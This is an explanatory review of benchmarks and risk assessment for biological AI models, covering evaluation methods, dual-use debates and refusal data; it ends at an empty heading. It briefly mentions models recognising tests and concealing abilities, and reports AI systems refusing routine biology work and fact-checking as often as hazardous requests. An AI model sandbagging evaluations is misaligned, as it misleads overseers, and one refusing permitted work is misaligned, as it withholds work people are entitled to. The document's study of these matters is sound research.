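# Capability Benchmarks and Risk Assessment for Biological AI Models

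## What biological AI models are and how they are tested

A biological AI model is any AI model used for biological work. The term covers both chatbots that answer a student's question about cell division and programs that read one string of DNA and return another. Researchers use these models to predict the shapes of proteins, look for drug candidates, compare vaccine strains and plan experiments. Some of the abilities behind this work are dual-use, meaning they can be used for harm as well as good. Specialists worry most about a pandemic that begins with a pathogen somebody made or altered with a model's help. Developers, government institutes and outside laboratories therefore test the models for both hazard and usefulness, and the two sets of tests overlap a good deal.

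Papers define "biological AI model" differently. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) includes any model that learns from large amounts of biological data or can do meaningful work on it, so a capable chatbot qualifies. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to models trained on biological data other than ordinary language, which excludes chatbots, although four of its five authors also worked on the earlier paper. A claim about "biological AI models" in one paper may therefore not hold for the models in another. The broader definition is better suited to a discussion of testing because much of the published testing concerns language models.

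### Language models, specialised tools and agents

A general language model, such as those in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, learns from very large amounts of text and responds with text. Without being built for biology, it can gather and combine scientific information, help plan an experiment, write analysis code and suggest why a procedure failed. For example, a doctoral student whose cell cultures keep dying can describe the steps and get a list of likely faults.

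A specialised biological tool learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to make predictions or designs. Many papers call it a biological design tool. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded structure from its sequence. According to the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), it learned from the experimentally determined structures of about 200,000 proteins. The review *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring* describes vaccine researchers using it when nobody has measured the structure they need. Genome models do comparable work on DNA. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learned from roughly nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life and can predict what a genetic variant does, which helps geneticists studying unexplained mutations.

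The research group Epoch AI collected 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, a count that includes some general language models. About half were for protein engineering or small-molecule design. Universities produced most of the models, whereas a few large companies build most of the leading language models.

Two differences between these tools and chatbots matter for testing. First, a language model can decline a request, so evaluators can measure its refusal rate, the share of requests that it or its provider's filter turns down. A protein or genome model works on sequences and structures and has no representation of what the user intends. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that such a model cannot refuse, and that controls outside it have to provide most of the protection. Second, Hanke and colleagues point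 out that developers build many specialised tools for one stated ability, so they know roughly what the tool will do before they train it. A language model's biological abilities are a by-product of general training, and developers discover them through testing.

An agent combines the two kinds. It is a language model with planning, memory and permission to run other software, including specialised biological tools. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a benign case, the Virtual Lab. Its agents acted as a lead investigator, several specialists and a critic. They used a protein language model, a version of AlphaFold and the design program Rosetta to propose 92 nanobodies (small antibody-like molecules) against newer COVID-19 variants. People set the direction, did the laboratory work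 and wrote about 1% of the text. More than 90% of the designs could be produced as soluble protein, and two gained the ability to bind newer variants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is far short of a medicine, because nobody had yet established how well the molecules neutralise the virus or whether they are safe.

An agent's abilities depend on both the language model and the software around it. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) reports an agent that matched specialised models and human experts at protein design, but only inside a purpose-built environment; careful prompting alone often failed to produce valid commands. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, warns that a language model combined with a biological tool may have abilities that testing each separately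 would miss.

### Why a high score can be good news and a warning

Health experts choose the strains for each seasonal flu vaccine months before the season begins, and protection can drop sharply if those strains do not match the ones that circulate. VaxSeer, a system that MIT researchers published in 2025, forecasts how good the match will be. Gordon describes its two parts in *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection*. The first estimates how widely each strain will spread, using a protein language model that accounts for the combined effects of mutations. The second estimates how well a given vaccine would neutralise each strain in a standard laboratory test. VaxSeer combines the two estimates into a "coverage score", which is in effect the quality of the match weighted by how common each strain is likely to be. The score has no lower limit and a maximum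 of zero, and scores closer to zero indicate a better match.

The researchers tested VaxSeer on ten past flu seasons. Effectiveness figures exist only for vaccines that people received, so they used a substitute measure, calculated from the strains that circulated and laboratory measurements of how well the vaccines matched them. On that measure, VaxSeer's choices beat the World Health Organization's in nine of the ten seasons for the subtype A/H3N2, and equalled or beat them in six of the ten for A/H1N1. *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* says the method "consistently selects" better-matched strains, which fits the A/H3N2 results better than the A/H1N1 results. The predicted scores also tracked real estimates of vaccine effectiveness, which gives some reason to trust the substitute.

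Such a result is useful to vaccine planners, but it depends partly on knowing how a virus changes and which variants will escape existing immunity, and that knowledge is also useful to other people. In an expert ranking that Hanke and colleagues cite, predicting immune escape was among the most concerning abilities. Epoch AI also identifies models that predict pathogen properties as a small category with particular relevance to biosecurity.

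VaxSeer's record supports little more than that. The system covers a single flu protein and ranks strains for a vaccine, and the ten-season comparison did not measure anything about misuse. Hanke and colleagues also stress that most specialised tools to date pose no substantial risk. A good score on this kind of ability is a reason to investigate the hazard, but the investigation still has to be done.

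### Benchmarks and the other ways of testing

The ten-season comparison is close in form to a capability benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that measures how well a model performs. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe harm is, given the model, its safeguards, its users and the other barriers to harm. Epoch AI separates the two when it records what developers do before a release. It counts threat modelling, a documented risk analysis or consultation with biosecurity experts as a risk assessment, and a test of whether the model can perform a risky task as a "risk-related evaluation". Evaluation results often inform a risk assessment, but a developer may complete either without the other.

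The most widely used terms for these tests come from the Frontier Model Forum, which published a preliminary classification of biological safety evaluations in December 2024. The classification sorts evaluations by method and domain.

Benchmarks are the cheapest method. Evaluators give each model the same multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions or practical tasks for an agent. They usually grade the results automatically and can repeat the test whenever a new model appears.

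In red-teaming, people (often subject specialists) question a model as an attacker might and adjust their approach based on its answers. This is useful for finding dangers that nobody thought to include in a question set, and it tests the model's safeguards. The results depend on who the testers were and how long they had, so they are harder to compare across models.

Controlled studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do on a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers assign participants, usually at random, to work with either a model or existing resources such as internet search, and then compare how the groups do on the same task. The task may take place on a computer or in a laboratory. Because a realistic trial could break weapons treaties or national security law, researchers often substitute a harmless procedure of similar difficulty,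 such as growing low-risk bacteria, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Researchers can then disagree about how well the harmless task stands in for the dangerous one.

The Forum's four domains describe what an evaluation is about:

- scientific knowledge, meaning general biological facts and concepts;
- scientific reasoning, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a figure;
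- hazardous biological knowledge, meaning detailed knowledge that would help with some step towards a biological weapon;
- automated processes, where the question is whether the system can carry out steps itself as well as describe them.

An evaluation in any of these domains is also a safeguard evaluation if it tests what a system still provides with its protections switched on. Evaluators run most other tests before those protections are in place, to measure what the model can do. Confusing the two leads to misread results. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), for example, seven of 15 language models refused every protein-design task. A zero for any of those seven reflects refusal and doesn't show how well the model can design proteins. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) addresses this by combining performance and refusal in a single measure.

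The first two domains on the list cover ordinary scientific competence, which a developer would also test to advertise a model to biologists. The Forum's list of published safety evaluations likewise includes LAB-Bench, a set of tasks drawn from everyday biology research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two new tests of this kind among the biological evaluations that OpenAI published with its latest model. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asks the model how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI says it wants to know whether a model could help researchers decide what to test. EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent new methods in computational biology, partly because OpenAI is concerned that open-ended creativity might lead to dangerous research that nobody can foresee.

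The classification covers only language models, and the Forum expected that other kinds of evaluation would be needed. In May 2025 Pannu and colleagues could find no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. Tests for such models now exist, but Chan and colleagues caution that some can be solved using only simple statistical features, such as sequence length. Results are also difficult to compare across companies, which GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* attributes to differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats. Some details will probably stay private because a full account of a test could itself be hazardous. The Frontier Model Forum addresses this problem in a separate brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

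### What a risk assessment needs besides a score

Risk depends first on who the user is, because the same answer helps some people more than others. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone amateur gains information and help with troubleshooting but still lacks hands-on skill and a laboratory. An organised group can pool skills and equipment. Insiders at a legitimate institution may already have got past the checks meant to stop them. State programmes start from a high level, so they probably gain least in relative terms, though a modest gain could matter more in their hands. Experts have not settled whether helping novices or speeding up experienced people is the larger danger.

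An assessor also has to ask what that user could do without the model. Pannu and colleagues treat the comparison with older technology, such as internet search engines, as central. A model may score very well on questions whose answers are in any textbook, but its uplift on those questions would be small. Benchmarks with no human comparison group cannot show how small the uplift is.

Safeguards can differ between two copies of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers variants of OpenAI's model with identical parameters but different protections. On one biosecurity test, an early variant without the separate filters that block biological requests rarely refused, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused every request. Assessors have to assume even less protection for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can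 download, because the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw access.

The National Academies observe that a biological threat becomes real only when somebody physically produces the agent, and they describe production as a significant bottleneck that AI design tools do not necessarily ease. Laboratory trials so far lend this some support. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up only at the bench, as a barrier, and so create a false sense of security. If Brent and McKelvey are right, a high benchmark score on written questions is a much better indicator of danger than most assessments assume.

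Any of these judgements can go out of date. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. Researchers have since used the Evo genome models to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and no published study has reported using AI to fully design a new human pathogen and then validating it in the laboratory. But any assessment that relied on the 2025 statement would need to be redone.

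The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the step from demonstrated ability to estimated risk as the main gap in the evidence, and leaves open whether current evaluations overstate or understate the danger. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide whether one test should both measure how useful a biological AI model is and serve as evidence of how dangerous it may be. When a result shows both large benefit and serious hazard, they also have to settle who may use the model, what users must first prove about themselves, and who makes those decisions.

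## Arguments for and against using one test for both performance and risk

Some developers already use one test for both purposes. According to Pannu and colleagues, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 evaluated it for biosecurity using ProteinGym, an existing benchmark of how well models design proteins and predict which variants will work. LAB-Bench, which tests language models on everyday research tasks, is also used for both purposes and is on the Frontier Model Forum's list of safety evaluations.

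Someone who defends using one test for both performance and risk could mean either that a performance score is useful evidence about risk or that it can replace a risk assessment. The arguments for joint use mostly support the first, weaker claim, but a developer that publishes a score without assessing risk any further is relying on the second.

### Arguments for a joint test

The most direct argument for using one test is that benefit and harm often come from the same ability, so a test of one is also a test of the other. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) note in *AI and biosecurity* that a model able to design a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, cite MegaSyn, a chemistry model for drug discovery that normally avoids toxic molecules. Its developers showed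 that they could use it to find such molecules instead.

Both examples involve abilities that are closely linked to a serious harm, and most biological abilities aren't. Pannu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to concentrate on a short list of "capabilities of concern". They base the list on US policy for laboratory research, where scientists and officials have spent years working out which experiments need a safety review. Bloomfield and colleagues name three categories: making a pathogen spread more easily, making it cause worse disease, and helping it evade the immune system or medical countermeasures. Pannu and colleagues give priority to abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a contagious disease can do far more damage than a toxin that doesn't spread. Of the AI examples they collected in 2025, researchers had fully realised and validated only one, which concerned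 immune evasion.

The list names abilities rather than particular pathogens. Pannu and colleagues accept that a list of pathogens is easier to apply, but they think it adapts poorly to new technology and can make people less watchful.

If they are right about what matters, the argument from shared abilities justifies joint testing for only a few benchmarks. A test of how well a model predicts immune escape would qualify. A test of whether it can read a graph in a journal article is much weaker evidence of danger, even if a developer reports both as safety tests.

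A joint test also saves money, because developers already run performance tests. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of building a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for an uplift study large enough to produce a clear result. Running the benchmark on each new model costs a fraction of that. Pannu and colleagues add that it would be very informative to find that most biological models lack the abilities of concern. The low cost is a reason to collect the score, but it doesn't make the score more trustworthy.

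A joint test would also change developers' incentives. SecureBio worries that a company could hold down its model's score on a hazard test while the underlying ability kept growing. A company that advertises the same score to biologists has a reason not to do that, but it also has a reason to push the score up. Chan and colleagues warn that developers can optimise a model for the metric without improving the ability behind it. In that case the test would overstate the hazard.

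Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that voluntary risk review is unreliable because academic developers face pressure to publish quickly, many lack expertise in biosecurity, and they have no standard method to follow. More than 100 people have signed the Responsible AI x Biodesign commitments, which include evaluating models before release, but Pannu and colleagues point out that the signatories did not define which capabilities they would test for. Bloomfield and colleagues note that nobody relies on voluntary agreements alone for research on human subjects or work on live Ebola virus. They want governments to require an independent evaluation of the most advanced biological models before release.

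This is a good argument for compulsory evaluation, but it gives little support to performance benchmarks in particular. Bloomfield and colleagues would choose which models to examine by their computing power and training data, not by a score. They would start with models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations on very large amounts of biological data, and with models that used less computing power but learned from especially sensitive data that is not widely available.

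In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) criticise computing thresholds because smaller models sometimes match larger ones, specialised biological tools need comparatively little computing power, and a developer can easily manipulate the share of biological data that makes a model count as "biological". A benchmark score, by contrast, measures what the model can do. However, a developer can't get a score until there is a model to test, but knows the computing budget and the training data before training begins.

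### Arguments against

A score describes a model and leaves out most of what a risk assessment has to consider, such as who the users are. This is Peppin and colleagues' main criticism, and they recommend analysing all the steps between a harmful intention and actual harm, not only the model's biological abilities. Their conclusion that AI posed no immediate biological risk describes the models of 2024 and is a poor guide to current ones, but their criticism of the method doesn't depend on that conclusion.

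Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how much an assessor has to add to a test result. Righetti estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow, from six quantities:

- how many people have a relevant level of training;
- what share of them could do the laboratory work;
- what share the authorities would catch or stop;
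- what share would try in a given year;
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic;
- how many people would then die.

In the main scenario, a more capable AI system raises the share of people who could do the work and, for some groups, the share who would try. The other four quantities stay the same. The central estimate of the yearly probability rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and the 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the analysis, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

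Righetti starts by supposing that a controlled trial has found an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates able to do the laboratory work with AI help, and that an expert panel has judged the system's help with planning satisfactory. An assessor who has only a benchmark score would first have to predict the result of such a trial, and SecureBio describes the link between scores and potential harm as poorly understood.

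*ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, offers a partial answer to this objection. It recommends precisely specified human baselines and tasks matched to individual steps in a pathway to harm, so that the results together indicate how far a model could get along it. Following both recommendations would address much of the objection as it applies to the model, but a risk assessment would still need separate estimates of intent, access to materials and the chance of getting caught.

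Scores can also misrepresent what a model can do. Chan and colleagues caution that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. According to SecureBio, a score will be too high if the answers have leaked into the training data, and too low if the testers prompt the model badly or don't give it the right tools, or if the model recognises the test and conceals its abilities. The main theme of *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review of hundreds of papers, is the gap between what evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

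Testing whether a model's dangerous designs work would require making them. Pannu and colleagues note that the risk of accidents led the US government to ask for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which resemble the harmless substitutes used in uplift trials. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest such a proxy for automated laboratories, with a threshold set in advance according to how much of the process the AI has taken over. As in uplift trials, evaluators can't safely confirm that the results carry over to the dangerous task.

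Using one test for both performance and risk also creates a conflict over publication. Scientists choosing a model want public benchmarks that anyone can inspect and repeat. But SecureBio argues that a highly valid hazard test should stay as close as possible to a specific threat, which may require keeping its contents entirely private. Making a joint test public enough for scientists would therefore tend to make it less specific about the hazard. SecureBio concedes that sharing the test privately with outside auditors reduces this problem only a little.

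Lu and Lewis think the dual-use framing directs policymakers towards limiting risk and often obscures the benefits, which are then considered only as something safety rules should reduce as little as possible. They want governments to pursue the benefits directly, for instance by funding AI work on new antibiotics and on treatments for extremely rare diseases, where commercial incentives can be too weak. Attaching a risk label to every strong biology score would probably make policymakers focus even more on risk at the expense of benefits.

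Lu and Lewis argue this point but do not measure how much risk labels deter research. Some related evidence suggests that precautions hinder legitimate work. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, many AI set-ups refused routine biology tasks about as often as tasks with a concealed hazard, or more often. When Turner used AI agents to fact-check the biosecurity review, nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner finished the checking by hand. Both cases concern safeguards that block requests, so they show what can follow from a risk label more than the effect of the label itself.

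Lu and Lewis want centrally provided benchmarks for the risks of biological AI, partly because leaving each developer to work out its own could slow innovation. They say governments could then require developers to use them. They object to a policy that considers hazard first and benefit second, not to testing itself, and a well-designed test is compatible with taking both hazard and benefit seriously.

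### Using the score as a first filter

A middle position is that a score should decide which models get a fuller risk assessment, but should not replace that assessment. SecureBio, which makes the clearest case for this view, argues that if a hazard requires a certain ability, and testers have seriously tried and failed to elicit it, they have grounds for thinking the model doesn't pose that hazard. A high score doesn't establish that the model does pose the hazard, because many other things have to go right for an attacker. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals, supports part of this view by arguing that uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests that evaluators can run on every model.

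Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model within its scope goes through automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI has set in advance. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and supporting software available. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

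The framework therefore lets OpenAI apply safeguards without a deep dive. This goes further than SecureBio's argument strictly supports, but it seems a reasonable precaution when a deep dive would take months. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also separated a preliminary assessment from a comprehensive one.

Bloomfield and colleagues also use the two-stage structure, but their first stage relies on computing and data criteria instead of a score. Peppin and colleagues don't propose a filter, although their whole-chain analysis could serve as the second stage of one.

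#### When the filter misses a hazard

SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. A filter makes the first mistake harder to correct because a model it clears may never get the assessment that would have exposed the problem. The mistake may be permanent if the model is open-weight.

A model can also pass a test legitimately and then be modified. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks of the release of Evo, the open-weight predecessor of Evo 2, other scientists had adapted it to a kind of work that its developers had tried to exclude. That adaptation was benign, but a pre-release score would not have covered it. Nor would such a score cover a language model that somebody later connects to biological tools, although the Frontier Model Forum notes that those tools differ a good deal in how much risk they add.

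OpenAI has some protection against these errors because it treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, checks its automated tests with periodic deep dives, and retests after significant changes such as releasing the weights. Developers can also set the threshold low, which reduces the number of missed hazards but increases the number of models that need further study.

#### When the filter flags too many models

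Anthropic (2026) described this problem with language models in February, when it announced the third version of its voluntary safety policy. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't enough to show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

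OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High biological and chemical capability, including the fastest and cheapest. The caution may well be justified, but a category that covers every model in the family doesn't help anyone decide which of them to study first.

Harder tests can restore some of the filter's usefulness. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many existing tasks no longer give evaluators much information, but a harder set still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are theoretically linked to real-world risk.

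SecureBio also suggests using a few large uplift studies to decide which benchmark scores to watch. Researchers would record the points where participants failed even with AI help, then look for benchmark tasks that test those points. If a newer model did better on those tasks, they would have some reason to expect more uplift from it. Immunologists similarly use an easily measured immune response to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. The approach requires benchmark results that reliably track what happens in the laboratory, and researchers have not yet found any.

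When a filter flags too many specialised tools, the burden would fall largely on academic groups, because universities build most of these models. A small group is less able than a large AI company to pay for a long assessment. The central testing that Lu and Lewis propose would ease this burden, as would the narrow scope that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend and their "presumption toward openness" when officials decide whether a tested model needs restrictions.

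### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

More research could settle several of these disagreements, including whether benchmark scores predict success in the laboratory and how much a lack of practical skill still limits people who have good written advice. It could also show whether the abilities of concern improve together, since Pannu and colleagues expect some correlation but say that it needs further study. If general biological performance also tracked those abilities closely, an ordinary benchmark would make a fairly good filter. If it didn't, developers would need separate tests for each ability on the list.

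Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Pannu and colleagues call accurate measurement "value-neutral", which is fair of the measurement itself, but choosing what to measure involves values. They acknowledge that putting pandemics first departs from traditional biosafety, which gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents. Choosing a threshold also involves values, because it means deciding how many harmless models to delay in order to catch one dangerous model. Lu and Lewis want the public to take part in such decisions, alongside scientists and technologists.

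The burden of proof also depends partly on values. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and they ask for sound threat models and rigorous tests before governments mandate assessments. SecureBio thinks that waiting for the best evidence has harms that critics rarely consider, and that decisions about biological risk have to tolerate more uncertainty than drug approval does. Both accept that current benchmarks are imperfect, but they disagree about what developers and governments should do in the meantime.

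## What tests of the models alone show

Most older tests without human users measure only what a model can do. Several from 2026 also measure which requests it refuses, so researchers can now check whether the safeguards block the right ones.

### Three capability benchmarks

WMDP-Bio, the oldest of the three, is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biological knowledge, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Its developers wanted to check whether "unlearning" (removing selected knowledge from a trained model) had worked. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, say that many of the questions resemble those in a science quiz. By June 2025 the leading models had overtaken the human experts and were close to a perfect score.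 A low score is also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues caution that a model may keep some of the hazardous ability even after unlearning lowers its score.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. It has 322 questions, some with images, about experiments that have gone wrong and what the scientist should change. Many depend on practical knowledge that people rarely write down. The test concentrates on virology methods with dual-use potential and leaves out overtly hazardous material. A model has to pick out every correct statement in a list, so guessing is unlikely to work. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

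Models soon passed that mark. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o already matched the median virologist and that the best model in the original VCT study scored 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that maintains the test, ran it on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored them all. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so current models would probably score above 52%. The comparison with experts is slightly inexact because SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions. It also compares single written answers, whereas someone with a failing experiment would consult the model repeatedly over days.

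*ABC-Bench* tests models as agents, giving them programming tools and, for some tasks, web search. The model has to produce working designs or code for three tasks that combine biology with software. A program scores the output from 0 to 1 against fixed criteria, with partial credit. For the human baseline, the researchers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python. The biologists had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. Their mean scores on the three tasks were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20.

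Eight models attempted each task ten times. On the two tasks that draw on well-documented methods, they scored between 0.51 and 1.00, and at least one model had a perfect score on each. The third task is the most clearly dual-use and has no published method. Four models refused it always or nearly always, and the other four scored between 0.39 and 0.78. Excluding refusals, every model did better than the median expert.

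The human baseline is probably too low as a measure of what experts can do with the tools they normally use. On the DNA design task, one model averaged 0.75 but outscored only 58% of the 12 experts. Five experts therefore did about as well or better, and the other seven must have scored close to zero, because the experts' mean was 0.33. The researchers say this is because the tasks reward coding. A biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated web tool, not a Python script, and several experts lost marks to programming errors. The researchers also suspect that early feedback would have helped people spend their time better.

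The researchers also tried one of the tasks in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a liquid-handling robot, and a person ran it with a standard commercial DNA assembly kit, passing error messages back to the model until the code worked. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. This is good evidence that the score reflects performance outside the simulator, at least for one routine procedure with a human assistant.

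### Saturation and what developers' evaluations measure

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the top, so it can no longer distinguish between them or measure further progress. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI developers in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were VCT and parts of WMDP and LAB-Bench, the set of everyday research tasks. All of these except VCT were already largely saturated.

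Ho and Berg think VCT is much more useful to an assessor than the other two. LAB-Bench was never meant to measure dangerous abilities, and in one part of it models have to find mistakes inserted into published protocols. Someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg still hesitate to infer much from a good VCT score, because question sets almost always leave out complications that matter in practice.

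Test designers guard against contamination, the leaking of questions or answers into the training data, in several ways. The VCT questions are meant to be impossible to answer from an internet search, *BioTIER* withholds some prompts so that its developers can detect leaks, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* publishes only two of its 107 tasks. However, withholding test material makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

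Developers already give outsiders little information about their other evaluations. Ho and Berg cite a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would apparently be 125%, and Anthropic's report did not say whether scores could go above 100%. Publishing such details does not look hazardous. As of June 2025, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information on whether they ran biological risk evaluations.

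Sceptics stress hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, and the evaluations also did little to resolve these objections. Ho and Berg think the point about skill is somewhat overstated, since virologists do not single it out as the main obstacle. They conclude that the evaluations were weak evidence that amateurs could build a weapon with a model's help. But they think Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations could not rule out the danger.

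MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons. In its newer assessments, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace expert researchers or speed them up considerably. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, from August 2026, says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

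Once models do better than experts, an expert baseline no longer helps to track their progress. Cai, who works on these tests at SecureBio, thinks the next generation will need different tools. One attempt is SecureBio's World Class Biology, which has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score, 63.2%, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, so the test can still measure improvement.

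### Tests that use biological sequences

The benchmarks above are for language models. In tests of specialised biological tools, the tool usually has to classify or score DNA or protein sequences. Chan and colleagues say that simple features are sometimes enough to solve these tests. For example, if one of two groups of organisms happens to have shorter sequences, a program could tell them apart just by counting letters. The proportions of the four DNA bases can also distinguish the groups, as can how often an organism uses each of the equivalent three-letter codes for the same amino acid.

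A high score on such a test could alarm an assessor for no reason or make a tool look more useful to scientists than it is. Chan and colleagues propose controlling for the simple features and seeing whether performance drops sharply. They add that a benchmark that really tests one model may be trivial pattern-matching for another, so the check has to be run on each model.

Language models can also write protein sequences, but non-specialists cannot tell a meaningful sequence from gibberish. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to assess such sequences with software. They gave 32 language models the 631 toxin-related protein-design requests in their benchmark, SPIKE-Bench. An output counted as a predicted risk only if the model complied, the sequence looked like a plausible natural protein, and a classifier predicted that it would be toxic. The share of outputs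 that met all three conditions ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%.

Across the 32 models, the refusal rate had almost no correlation with the predicted-risk rate (−0.05). If refusals were a dependable safeguard, the correlation would be strongly negative. One model refused 42% of the requests and another refused none, yet both had a predicted-risk rate of about 24%. Among the ten models that refused nothing, the rate ranged from 0% to 24.4%, because some of them were bad at writing proteins.

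Refusal can help, even though its correlation with predicted risk across all 32 models was near zero. All five models that refused more than 90% of requests had predicted-risk rates of 1.1% or less. Among the other 27, models that refused more tended to have higher rates, apparently because models with partial safeguards were also more capable. These two patterns cancel out in the overall correlation. Quan and colleagues found that the ability to write plausible sequences strongly predicted the risk score, even after they accounted for refusals. An assessor therefore needs both the refusal rate and the risk score, since a low risk score may come from good safeguards or from lack of ability. Lack of ability stops being a protection when the developer releases a better model.

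These results concern only predicted risk, because Quan and colleagues did not make any of the proteins. They state that passing the three filters does not establish that a sequence could be produced or would have any effect. The toxicity classifier also judges a sequence only by its proportions of amino acids, which is the kind of simple feature that Chan and colleagues warn about. For most models, it flagged more than 90% of the sequences it assessed, so it did little to distinguish the models. Quan and colleagues ran several checks on the classifier, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding about refusals.

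### When refusals get into the scores

Evaluators can leave out refused questions, as *ABC-Bench* does, to avoid mistaking refusal for inability, but the score then covers only the questions the model answered. SecureBio often reports scores corrected this way too. In its tests of GPT-5.5, the only models that scored higher on a test about high-concern pathogens were GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90%. Nobody knows whether the few questions that Opus 4 answered were typical of the test.

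Refusals are not always complete either. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused in 23% of its attempts at the most sensitive *ABC-Bench* task, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. An evaluator who counted only the statements of refusal would overestimate the protection that refusals provide.

The problem became more awkward with Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with additional safeguards for high-risk biology. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how these safeguards affected outside testing. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any prompt that the safeguards flagged, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Through the programming interface that most evaluators used, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and evaluators could either score it as a failure or send the prompt to the older model.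 A published score for a heavily protected model may therefore measure the model, its safeguards or a mixture of two models.

### Scoring usefulness and caution together

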